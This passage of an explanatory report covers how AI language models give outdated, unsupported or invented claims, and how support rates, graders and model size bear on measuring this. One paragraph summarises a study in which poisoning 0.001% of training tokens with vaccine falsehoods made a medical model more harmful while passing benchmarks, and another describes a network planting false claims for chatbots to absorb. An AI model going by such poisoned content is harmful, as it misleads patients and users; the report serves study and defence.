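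Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a similar preference for older facts in four small open models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new names for 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. The old name scored higher in 53–54% of cases. Among the changes for which a model could produce the new name when given a date, 4–10% were clear conflicts, where the model had stored the new fact but preferred the old one. Putting a date at the start of the question recovered the new name in 61–81% of these conflicts. A date therefore helps if the model has learned the newer fact, but otherwise the model needs a source.

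Tests of changing facts can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in several established benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% had outdated answers by July 2025. A model that gives the current answer to such a question is marked wrong, so a score on an old benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model is up to date.

### Superseded medical advice

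Guan and colleagues built 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of clinical guidelines, each an older version and the newer one that replaced it. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, chose them 54% and 27% of the time. Both models are old by now, so the exact rates are less useful than the pattern that each model chose the outdated recommendation more often than the two other wrong answers combined.

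Models did even worse on questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended. Their accuracy was 25–54% of their accuracy on current advice. This matters for explanations of how treatment has changed, or of why a doctor made a decision ten years ago.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outdated cancer advice is harder to detect when a model supports it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A reader who looks up that evidence will find real trials that did support the advice at the time.

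The outdated fact may also be an unstated assumption. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and omitted that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024.

### Retracted papers used as support

A journal retracts a paper by publishing a notice, but the paper's claims remain in every article that has repeated them. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (2025) notes that most citations made after a retraction are still positive. Training data drawn from this literature will therefore contain far more text that relies on a retracted paper than text that reports its retraction.

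An article reposted on the AI Incident Database describes two tests of OpenAI models from 2024. In one, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It cited retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three. In the other, GPT-4o mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers and never mentioned a retraction or similar concern.

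The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT about individual claims from retracted papers, it judged them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false in 1% of cases. Some of the favourable answers may have been right, because journals also retract papers for reasons that don't make the findings false, such as plagiarism or duplicate publication. ChatGPT also failed to mention any retraction among the 217 papers studied, which is harder to excuse.

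To screen a reference list for retracted papers, it is much better to check each paper's page on the journal's website than to ask a chatbot. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. The chatbots identified retractions unreliably and gave different results when asked again. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that no free AI tool reliably detects or excludes retracted studies.

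### Does a larger model give fewer outdated answers?

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size on outdated answers. Hossain and colleagues come closest, comparing two Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that share their architecture and training data. The larger model showed clear conflicts between old and new facts more often, at 7.1% against 4.1%. But each percentage covers only the changes for which that model could produce the new name, so the two percentages are based on different sets of facts. The comparison also measured probabilities instead of written answers.

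Other evidence is indirect and mixed. Cheng and colleagues found the same effective cutoff at every size within two families of models, as expected when the training data is the same. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), a model 60% larger than another lost predictive accuracy on newer text just as quickly. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found that larger models deteriorated less, but on tasks such as picking out names in a text. A larger model can store more facts, old and new, but none of this evidence shows that size alone makes it give the newer one.

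### Claims that nobody has established

Outdated facts were once true, but some claims reach a model before anyone has properly checked them, and others were deliberately made up.

Some facts come from a single unreliable source. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited entries from Wikidata, a public database that many websites and AI tests draw on, and found that about 75% of the entries it checked for company headquarters were out of date. The database placed Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. It also listed the foundry that cast Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* as the work's creator. If ten websites copy an entry like this, a reader who finds all ten still has only one source. Hossain and colleagues also took their data on office-holders from Wikidata, and checked the records automatically rather than by hand.

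Models can also turn a limited finding into a general one. For example, a paper might report that a drug reduced pain in a trial of 200 adults, and a model's summary might state that the drug reduces pain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original texts in 26–73% of cases, and most models overgeneralised even when asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten have since been replaced.

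Finally, some people publish false material hoping that models will absorb it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues used different questions and found a much lower rate of about 5%. They argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on the subject. If a topic has only five genuine pages, 50 planted ones make up 91% of the total.

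Well-covered subjects aren't completely safe either. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 generated articles. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful content. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a buyer could not have detected the problem from those scores. However, the researchers inserted the articles directly into the training data, while someone publishing on the open web would have to get past the developer's filters.

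### A procedure for checking

The first step is to mark every claim that could have changed. This includes claims about office-holders, prices, laws, records, counts, software features and recommended treatments, and anything described as "current", "latest" or "largest". Unstated thresholds that the reasoning uses should be marked too. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on the circumstances. For example, the name of a country's leader may need checking once a year in normal times and every day during a political crisis.

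The next step is to find the date that each marked claim belongs to. The model's announced cutoff doesn't give this date, since the claim may come from text that is years older, and the model's own account of its cutoff is even less reliable. Asking the question again with "as of" and today's date can produce a newer answer, but only a dated source can settle which answer is right. For a research finding, that source should be the original paper, which shows how cautiously the researchers worded the result and whom they studied. The journal's page shows whether the paper has been corrected or retracted.

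The writer should check a claim that may be out of date against a recent source, or put its date in the explanation. "Saturn has 145 known moons" is out of date, but "Saturn had 145 known moons as of May 2023" is true. Adding a date to "Bình Dương is a province next to Ho Chi Minh City" isn't enough, because a reader might assume that Bình Dương is still a province. It is better to write "Bình Dương was a separate province until July 2025, when it became part of Ho Chi Minh City". If nobody can find a date or a source for a claim, and the explanation works without it, the writer should leave the claim out.

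## Measuring how much of an explanation is false

A writer who has checked an explanation claim by claim can count the results and use the count to compare two drafts or two models. The count depends on choices that are seldom reported with the score. Two careful checkers who agree on every fact could find support for 47% or 70% of the claims in the Saturn paragraph, depending on how finely they split it.

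### The procedure

1. Split the explanation into claims. "Saturn has 145 known moons, more than Jupiter" contains two, since one can be false while the other is true.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. A checker who sees only "Most are small irregular moons" has to guess what "most" refers to.
3. Drop opinions and advice. No evidence could settle whether Saturn's moons are more interesting than Jupiter's.
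4. Look for evidence on each claim, in kinds of source chosen beforehand.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The result is the support rate.

The Saturn paragraph contains no opinions, so all eight claims stay in.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn has 145 known moons as of December 2026 | Bonnell and colleagues list 293 | Contradicted |
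| Saturn has more known moons than Jupiter | Bonnell and colleagues: 293 against 115 | Supported |
| Most of Saturn's known moons are small irregular moons | Bonnell and colleagues | Supported |
| Saturn's irregular moons travel on distant, tilted orbits | Bonnell and colleagues | Supported |
| Astronomers find moons this faint by combining many images of one patch of sky | UBC's account of the 2023 discoveries | Supported |
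| Astronomers estimate that Saturn has about three times as many irregular moons as Jupiter, down to about 3 km | *Evidence for a Recent Collision* | Supported |
| Saturn has this surplus because a collision shattered a mid-sized moon 100 million years ago | UBC's releases only suggest a collision, and use it to explain something else | Not found |
| Halvorsen and Pike confirmed this in a 2022 paper | No trace of the authors or the paper | Not found |

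Five of the eight claims have support, so the support rate is 62.5%. A hurried checker who finds a release mentioning a collision might label the seventh claim supported, which would raise the rate to 75%. If the checker also relied on a page from May 2023 for the number of moons, the rate would be 87.5%.

### From FActScore to current versions

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern in *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies, split each one into single-fact statements, and had people check the statements against Wikipedia. The checkers found support for 58% of the statements from the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Biographies suit this method because they consist largely of dates, places and jobs. Explanations contain more claims about causes, which a single sentence in an encyclopedia can rarely confirm or refute.

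Wei, Yang and colleagues extended the method to 38 topics in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They used a language model to help write LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions, and built an automatic checker called SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to stand alone, discards those irrelevant to the question, and runs Google searches before labeling the rest. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) made step 3 stricter by extracting only claims that evidence could settle.

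More recent versions keep these steps but use stronger graders. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each response that were relevant to the request. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, using a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Step 2 is less important here because these graders could also see the whole response, including what "most" refers to.

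On questions from LongFact and FActScore, GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. It did only slightly better than o3 on SimpleQA's short questions without web access, answering 40% of them wrongly compared with o3's 46%. A score on a short-answer test such as SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience is therefore a poor guide to the share of false claims in an explanation. One likely reason is that a short question requires a specific obscure fact, which a model writing an explanation can often leave out.

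### How finely to split

Suppose a checker splits the Saturn paragraph further, counting "small", "irregular", "distant" and "tilted" as separate claims. The collision becomes three claims (that it happened, when it happened and that it caused the surplus), and the invented reference becomes four (its authors, title, year and finding). Seven of the resulting 15 claims, or 47%, have support. If the checker still splits the description of the moons but counts the collision and the reference as one claim each, seven of ten claims, or 70%, have support.

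No single level of detail is correct for splitting an explanation into claims, so a comparison is fair only if every explanation is split by the same rule. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore results depend on the splitting method. Support rates from tests that split explanations differently therefore can't be compared.

A checker also loses the explanation if it splits a causal claim at the word "because". It could split "The surplus exists because a collision shattered a moon" into "There is a surplus" and "A collision shattered a moon". Both might be true, but the checker would not have tested whether the collision caused the surplus. It should keep the causal claim whole, even if it also tests the parts separately.

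True claims can add up to a false paragraph. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes biographies that mix details of two people with the same name. Each sentence matches a real page about one of them, so FActScore can give the biography a high score even though the person it describes doesn't exist. The checker has to establish which person each claim is about before looking for evidence.

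### What counts as evidence

A checker who accepts only Wikipedia will fail to find support for many true but obscure claims. Accepting any web page provides support for more claims, including false ones that many sites have copied. Old pages, such as the Cool Cosmos page on Saturn's moons, can also make a correct claim look false. If the model searched the web, the grader may use the same mistaken page and mark the error as correct.

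How a test treats claims with no evidence either way can change the score more than any of this. If the test leaves them out, the Saturn paragraph scores 83%, with five of its six remaining claims supported. The invented paper then does not lower the score, because nobody has published a page denying that Halvorsen and Pike exist. An "error rate" that counts only contradicted claims has the same weakness. It would be one in eight for this paragraph, although three of the eight claims lack support. For explanations, it is safer to count "not found" claims against the model and list them separately, so that readers can see which ones may simply be obscure.

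Even a perfect support rate covers only factual accuracy. The unfaithful explanation for recommending *The Bourne Identity* would have scored 100%.

### Stopping short, empty explanations from scoring best

The easiest way to get a high support rate is to write very little. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), software researcher Martin Monperrus asked dozens of models for a biography of himself and checked the results from his own knowledge. One Qwen model made no errors because it answered only that there was no widely recognised person of that name. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest response of all and also made no errors. The longest response was eight times as long and contained at least ten errors.

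Wei and colleagues dealt with this by combining two measures. Precision, P, is the support rate: S/(S + N), where S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. Recall, R, is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. The combined score is

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

and it is zero if no claim has support. The formula gives a high score only when both P and R are high. The table below applies it to four versions of the Saturn explanation, for a reader who wants eight supported claims.

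| Version | Supported | Unsupported | Support rate | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturn has more known moons than Jupiter" | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Original paragraph | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| Original plus ten trivial truths, such as "Jupiter is a planet" | 15 | 3 | 83% | 0.91 |
| Corrected: dated count, collision as a suggestion, no invented paper | 7 | 0 | 100% | 0.93 |

The one-sentence version correctly drops to last place, but the padded version nearly matches the corrected one, although it still contains all three faults. *Core* (2024) counters padding by counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. For an explanation, a checker can also list in advance the points that a good answer must cover, then measure recall against that list.

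Tests that award points for useful content have the opposite bias, since longer answers have more chances to earn them. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On the main version of the test, an answer loses about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scores higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment (64.2 against 63.1) but lower after it (50.9 against 57.7), because its answers were about 45% longer.

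### How often automatic graders are wrong

Min and colleagues reported that their automatic version of FActScore estimated models' overall scores with an error of less than 2%. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so it may have labelled fewer than 98% of individual claims correctly.

SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 individual claims. Wei and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any where it and the human checkers made the same mistake.

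OpenAI found a similar level of agreement, 75%, between a later grader and people. When its researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to have caught errors the people had missed. Human labels are therefore a weak standard for judging a grader, particularly if the people had only a few minutes for each claim.

Monperrus had a better standard, though for only one subject. He gave five models his list of false statements about himself and asked which of the statements appeared in each biography.

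| Grader | Share of its flags that were right | Share of known errors it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% |

This task is much easier than ordinary fact-checking because the graders already had the list of errors. Even so, the best grader missed one error in eight. Gemini 3 Pro graded well but still made four errors when it wrote a biography of Monperrus.

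Grader mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model is wrong on a share e of its claims, and the grader misses a share m of the false claims and wrongly flags a share f of the true ones, the grader will report an error rate of

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

If a grader misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones, it will flag 18.4% of the claims from a model that is wrong on 20% of them, which is close to the real rate. For a model that is wrong on 2% of its claims, the grader will flag 4.5%, more than double the real rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims will be true.

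A buyer can correct for this by having a knowledgeable person recheck the flagged claims and a random sample of the others. The sample has to be fairly large. If four claims out of 100 are false, the real rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. It also helps to take the claims from many explanations, since errors within one explanation often have a common cause.

### The arithmetic of length

A small error rate per claim can still make a long explanation unreliable. If each claim is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, an explanation with n claims contains at least one error with probability

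1 − (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 2% and 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 4.5% | 21% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

A model can be wrong on only about one claim in 390 if 95% of its 20-claim explanations are to be free of errors.

Real errors don't follow this formula exactly, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5 show. OpenAI ran its models, with browsing, on requests representative of real ChatGPT use. Its grader counted the wrong claims and the responses with at least one major error. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's figures, using the average number of claims per response.

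| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 main (the faster version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

GPT-5 Thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, 29% of its responses would contain at least one error, but only 4.8% contained a major error.

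Severity could explain the whole gap. If one in seven of GPT-5 Thinking's wrong claims was major and the errors were independent, about 4.8% of its responses would contain a major error. By the same calculation, about two in nine of o3's wrong claims would have to be major, so GPT-5 Thinking's errors may have been milder as well as fewer.

The other possible cause is clustering, where one response contains several errors and most contain none. A wrong assumption early in an answer can cause this. Clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per response on average. If all of them were major, they would have to fall in just 4.8% of the responses, with about seven in each, and nearly every claim in a typical affected response would be wrong. A mixture of the two causes is more plausible. If a third of the wrong claims were major, the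 affected responses would contain between two and three each.

The 4.8% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of responses were free of errors, and readers can't tell from the published figures how many were.

### Giving claims different weights

Suppose a model writes two explanations of why a doctor wouldn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, each with ten claims. One dates Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin to 1929 instead of 1928. The other has the right year but includes the false claim that antibiotics kill viruses. Both have a support rate of 90%, but the first still explains the doctor's decision, while the second makes it look like a mistake.

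A checker can find the important claims by deleting each one in turn, or replacing it with its opposite, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The checker can then weight each claim by importance, so that the support rate becomes the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If the claim about what antibiotics kill has a weight of 9 and each of the other nine claims has a weight of 1, the explanation with the wrong year scores 94% and the one with the false premise scores 50%.

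The weight of 9 is arbitrary, and a different weight would give a different score. OpenAI's division into major and minor errors is a simpler form of weighting that readers can understand without a formula. For a single explanation, it may be best to give the ordinary support rate and then name any essential claim that failed.

Removing the outdated count from the Saturn paragraph would not harm the answer. Without the collision, the paragraph would still describe the surplus but not explain it. The invented paper matters because it is the only evidence offered for the collision. Yet each of these three claims lowers the support rate by the same 12.5 percentage points.

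### OpenAI's results since GPT-5

OpenAI's 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use a harder test, made up of ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measures how often a new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user reported. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

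For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI ran the test on Astra, which made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was especially large at very low reasoning effort, which suggests that Astra depends less on a long chain of reasoning to avoid factual mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents those two cheaper models as sharing Astra's advances in factuality, since OpenAI trained them with similar methods.

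These conversations are harder than average use because users flagged them as containing errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in everyday use, so they are not comparable with the 4.5% for GPT-5.

The selection can also make a new model seem more accurate than an older one when the two are equally accurate. For example, two models might each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. On a test made up of questions the first model got wrong, the first might fail every time, while the second fails about 10% of the time. This could explain part of Astra's lead if GPT-5.6 Sol shares more mistakes than Astra does with the models that users flagged.

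Most of the other published results are relative improvements. According to the *Public evidence library*, a site that catalogues companies' claims, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on user-flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in August that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. These reductions can't be multiplied together because the first two count inaccurate claims and the third counts responses containing errors.

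Absolute figures can be just as hard to compare. Aigazine, a news site, reports a later OpenAI test in which GPT-5 Thinking was wrong on 1.1% of claims and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. The original card gave 4.5% and 4.8% for the same model. One rate fell to a quarter while the other rose by half, which suggests that the requests, the grader or the length of the answers changed. It is more informative to compare models within the later test, where GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses.

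### Asking the same question again

A support rate describes only the explanations that someone checked, and the model may write a different explanation the next time it is asked. Asking the same question repeatedly tests whether the model gets it right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026, and the best model scored 92.4% on it. Its 544 text and image questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must be consistently right across repeated attempts and the variations.

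The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% when one success in four was enough, but they passed an average of only 85.8% of families when every answer had to be right. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. Some drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four answers right only 89% of the time. Weaker models dropped much further, and the largest gap between the two ways of scoring was 80 percentage points.

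These figures don't measure how often explanations are wrong. Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed in trials, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions.

A checker can still use this method by requesting the same explanation five times, with slightly different wording and in separate conversations, and comparing the claims. Invented details often change from one attempt to the next, as Adam Kalai's birthday did. A fault that appears in only 10% of attempts will be absent from all five about 59% of the time, so five matching answers are weak evidence of reliability. They are even weaker evidence of truth, because a model can repeat an outdated fact every time. If a chatbot had written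 the Saturn paragraph, asking it again might well have produced two other names in place of Halvorsen and Pike, but the same count of 145 moons.

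## Choosing a model: what greater size corrects and what it does not

A larger model usually costs more to run, and buyers often assume that the extra money pays for fewer factual errors. That depends on how often the model lacks the right answer, and on how often it guesses when it does. For short questions,

share of wrong answers = (share the model can't answer correctly) × (share of those that it gets wrong instead of abstaining)

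Greater size mostly increases how many questions a model can answer, while whether it guesses at the rest depends much more on how the developer trained it. A model that can answer 60 questions out of 100 and guesses wrong on the rest gives 40 wrong answers. A larger model that can answer 80 and also guesses wrong on the rest gives 20. But the smaller model would give only four wrong answers if it declined to answer 36 of the 40 questions it couldn't answer.

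### When larger models did worse

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The largest models were generally the least truthful. They had learned the web's text better, including its misconceptions. Smaller models did better partly because their answers were often too vague to be false.

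*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models in three families. The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided.

Developers have since trained some models to abstain far more often, so neither result is a safe guide to current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that, as of late 2025, accuracy on difficult factual questions still clearly rose with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently guess or hallucinate less.

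### How recall depends on size and subject

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how a model's recall depends on its size and the subject's obscurity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The OpenAlex database holds 8.5 million works on one topic, health, but only 32 on another, preventing school dropout in rural areas. SourceVerify, an automatic service, compared the titles, authors, years and other details of 8,913 references with real records. Matching details raised a reference's score, and contradicted ones lowered it. Multiplying that score by a relevance rating gave a quality score from 0 to 1.

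The prompt required ten references and no commentary, which left the models little room to abstain. They produced 98% of the references requested. The study is therefore good evidence about what models can recall, but provides little evidence about whether they would guess if they had a choice.

For 16 of the models, the researchers fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

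P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for how much of the training data covers it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the formula's predictions for three model sizes.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
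| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network has to store many more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other when the model retrieves one. With N directions, two facts typically overlap by about 1/√N. The model recalls a fact if its signal is stronger than the interference, and facts that appear often in training leave stronger signals.

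More parameters reduce the interference by providing more directions, but halving it takes four times as many directions. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of parameters grows as the 2.52nd power of the network's width. If the width sets the number of directions, halving the interference would take about 33 times as many parameters. The real figure is probably lower, since a deeper network can also store more.

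This account explains why the formula adds the logarithms of P and S, since the logarithm of a signal-to-noise ratio becomes a sum. It doesn't imply the S-shaped curve, which the researchers chose because it keeps quality between 0 and 1.

### Trading size against obscurity

The curve is roughly straight near its middle. Smith and colleagues report that quality rises by about 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters and by about 0.080 for each tenfold increase in works on the topic. A topic that is 10,000 times rarer is four tenfold steps down, which lowers quality by 4 × 0.080 = 0.32. Offsetting that loss takes 0.32/0.224 = 1.43 tenfold increases in parameters, or roughly 27 times as many.

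The figure of 27 is rough because the slope for size was fitted to Llama models alone and the slope for topics to all four families. The joint formula estimates both effects from the same data and gives 4 × 0.46/1.48 = 1.24 steps, or about 17 times as many parameters. On either estimate, a much larger model may handle an obscure topic only about as well as a smaller one handles a famous topic.

Greater size is not a realistic remedy for the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rural topic would take a model of about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

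Greater size also changes the kind of errors a model makes. Llama 3.2 1B, with a billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years, a repetition anyone would notice. SourceVerify could fully verify 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and could not verify 42% at all. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the figures were 72% and 13%. Most of the remaining references fell in between, typically real papers with a wrong detail. They made up about 40% of the imperfect references at 8 billion parameters and about 54% at 405 billion. So the larger model gives fewer bad references, but a quick search for the title will expose a smaller share of them.

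The larger model also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. A small model's correct references may therefore be mostly the classics of a field, which is a drawback if the explanation needs recent or specialised work.

### What size leaves unexplained

Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and adding topic raises this to 60%. Within a single model family, size explains 74–94% of the variation in average quality, although for some families this figure is based on only three models.

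Much of the remaining variation in scores may reflect training, so a buyer who knows only the number of parameters could easily choose the wrong model. Among models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05 with reasoning off. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36, well below the 0.61 of Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models were not always better either, as Llama 3.3 70B, the successor to Llama 3.1 at the same size, scored only 0.45.

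Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in a study that relies on it. His co-authors therefore ran the comparison with human reviewers without him. SourceVerify's ratings matched the reviewers' in 94.4% of cases. Its only mistakes were failures to confirm real papers, so it may have slightly understated the models' recall.

The study only observed differences between existing models. References are also just one kind of fact, and publications repeat them unusually often. The formula may be a useful guide to how quickly recall declines with obscurity, but its coefficients shouldn't be applied directly to dates, mechanisms or measurements.

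### Impossible requests and plausible names

Greater size helps a model recognise some kinds of false premises much more than others. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that contained a trap, nearly all of them impossible to satisfy as worded. Some requests contradicted a theorem or themselves, such as one for an exact count of the different items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others relied on something that could exist but doesn't, such as a package (a bundle of ready-made code) with a believable name.

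The table shows how often models responded as if the impossible thing were real.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and over (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The difference fits the earlier account of why models guess. A model can learn from textbooks that certain tasks are impossible and apply the rule to a new case, but it can't use a rule to work out that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". The name follows the usual pattern, and 16 of the 17 models responded as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them at 671 billion parameters, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

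However, a model could avoid the error without establishing that the package is missing. It could reply that it doesn't recognise the name and suggest checking the registry, the public list of published packages. That reply would also be right if someone had published the package after the model's knowledge cutoff. The error is partly a failure to abstain, which may be why size alone does so little to fix it.

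OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a closer comparison because they belong to one family and share a training recipe. Both had an overall error rate of 46%. The larger model made slightly fewer errors on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as many on plausible names (80% against 79%). This is the study's best evidence on size, but the two models differ less than their names suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many per token.

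Other comparisons suggest that training can outweigh size. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B erred on 37% of all requests, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 erred on 53%. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, erred on 31% of plausible names, half the average for its size group, but it still presented half of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages as real.

The wording of the request also mattered. Models erred 64% of the time when asked for an example "for our internal docs", compared with 43–44% when the request was a casual question or came from someone learning the language. The 21-point gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points, but it is a concern for anyone who uses a model to write documentation. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%.

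An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the responses, and its labels matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 138. The requests deliberately named something false, so the percentages show how models respond to a user's false premise, not how often they invent a package unprompted.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

The AA-Omniscience benchmark reports what a model knows separately from what it does when it doesn't know. It asks difficult questions with short answers about law, health, business, software and other subjects. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A grading model then marks each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

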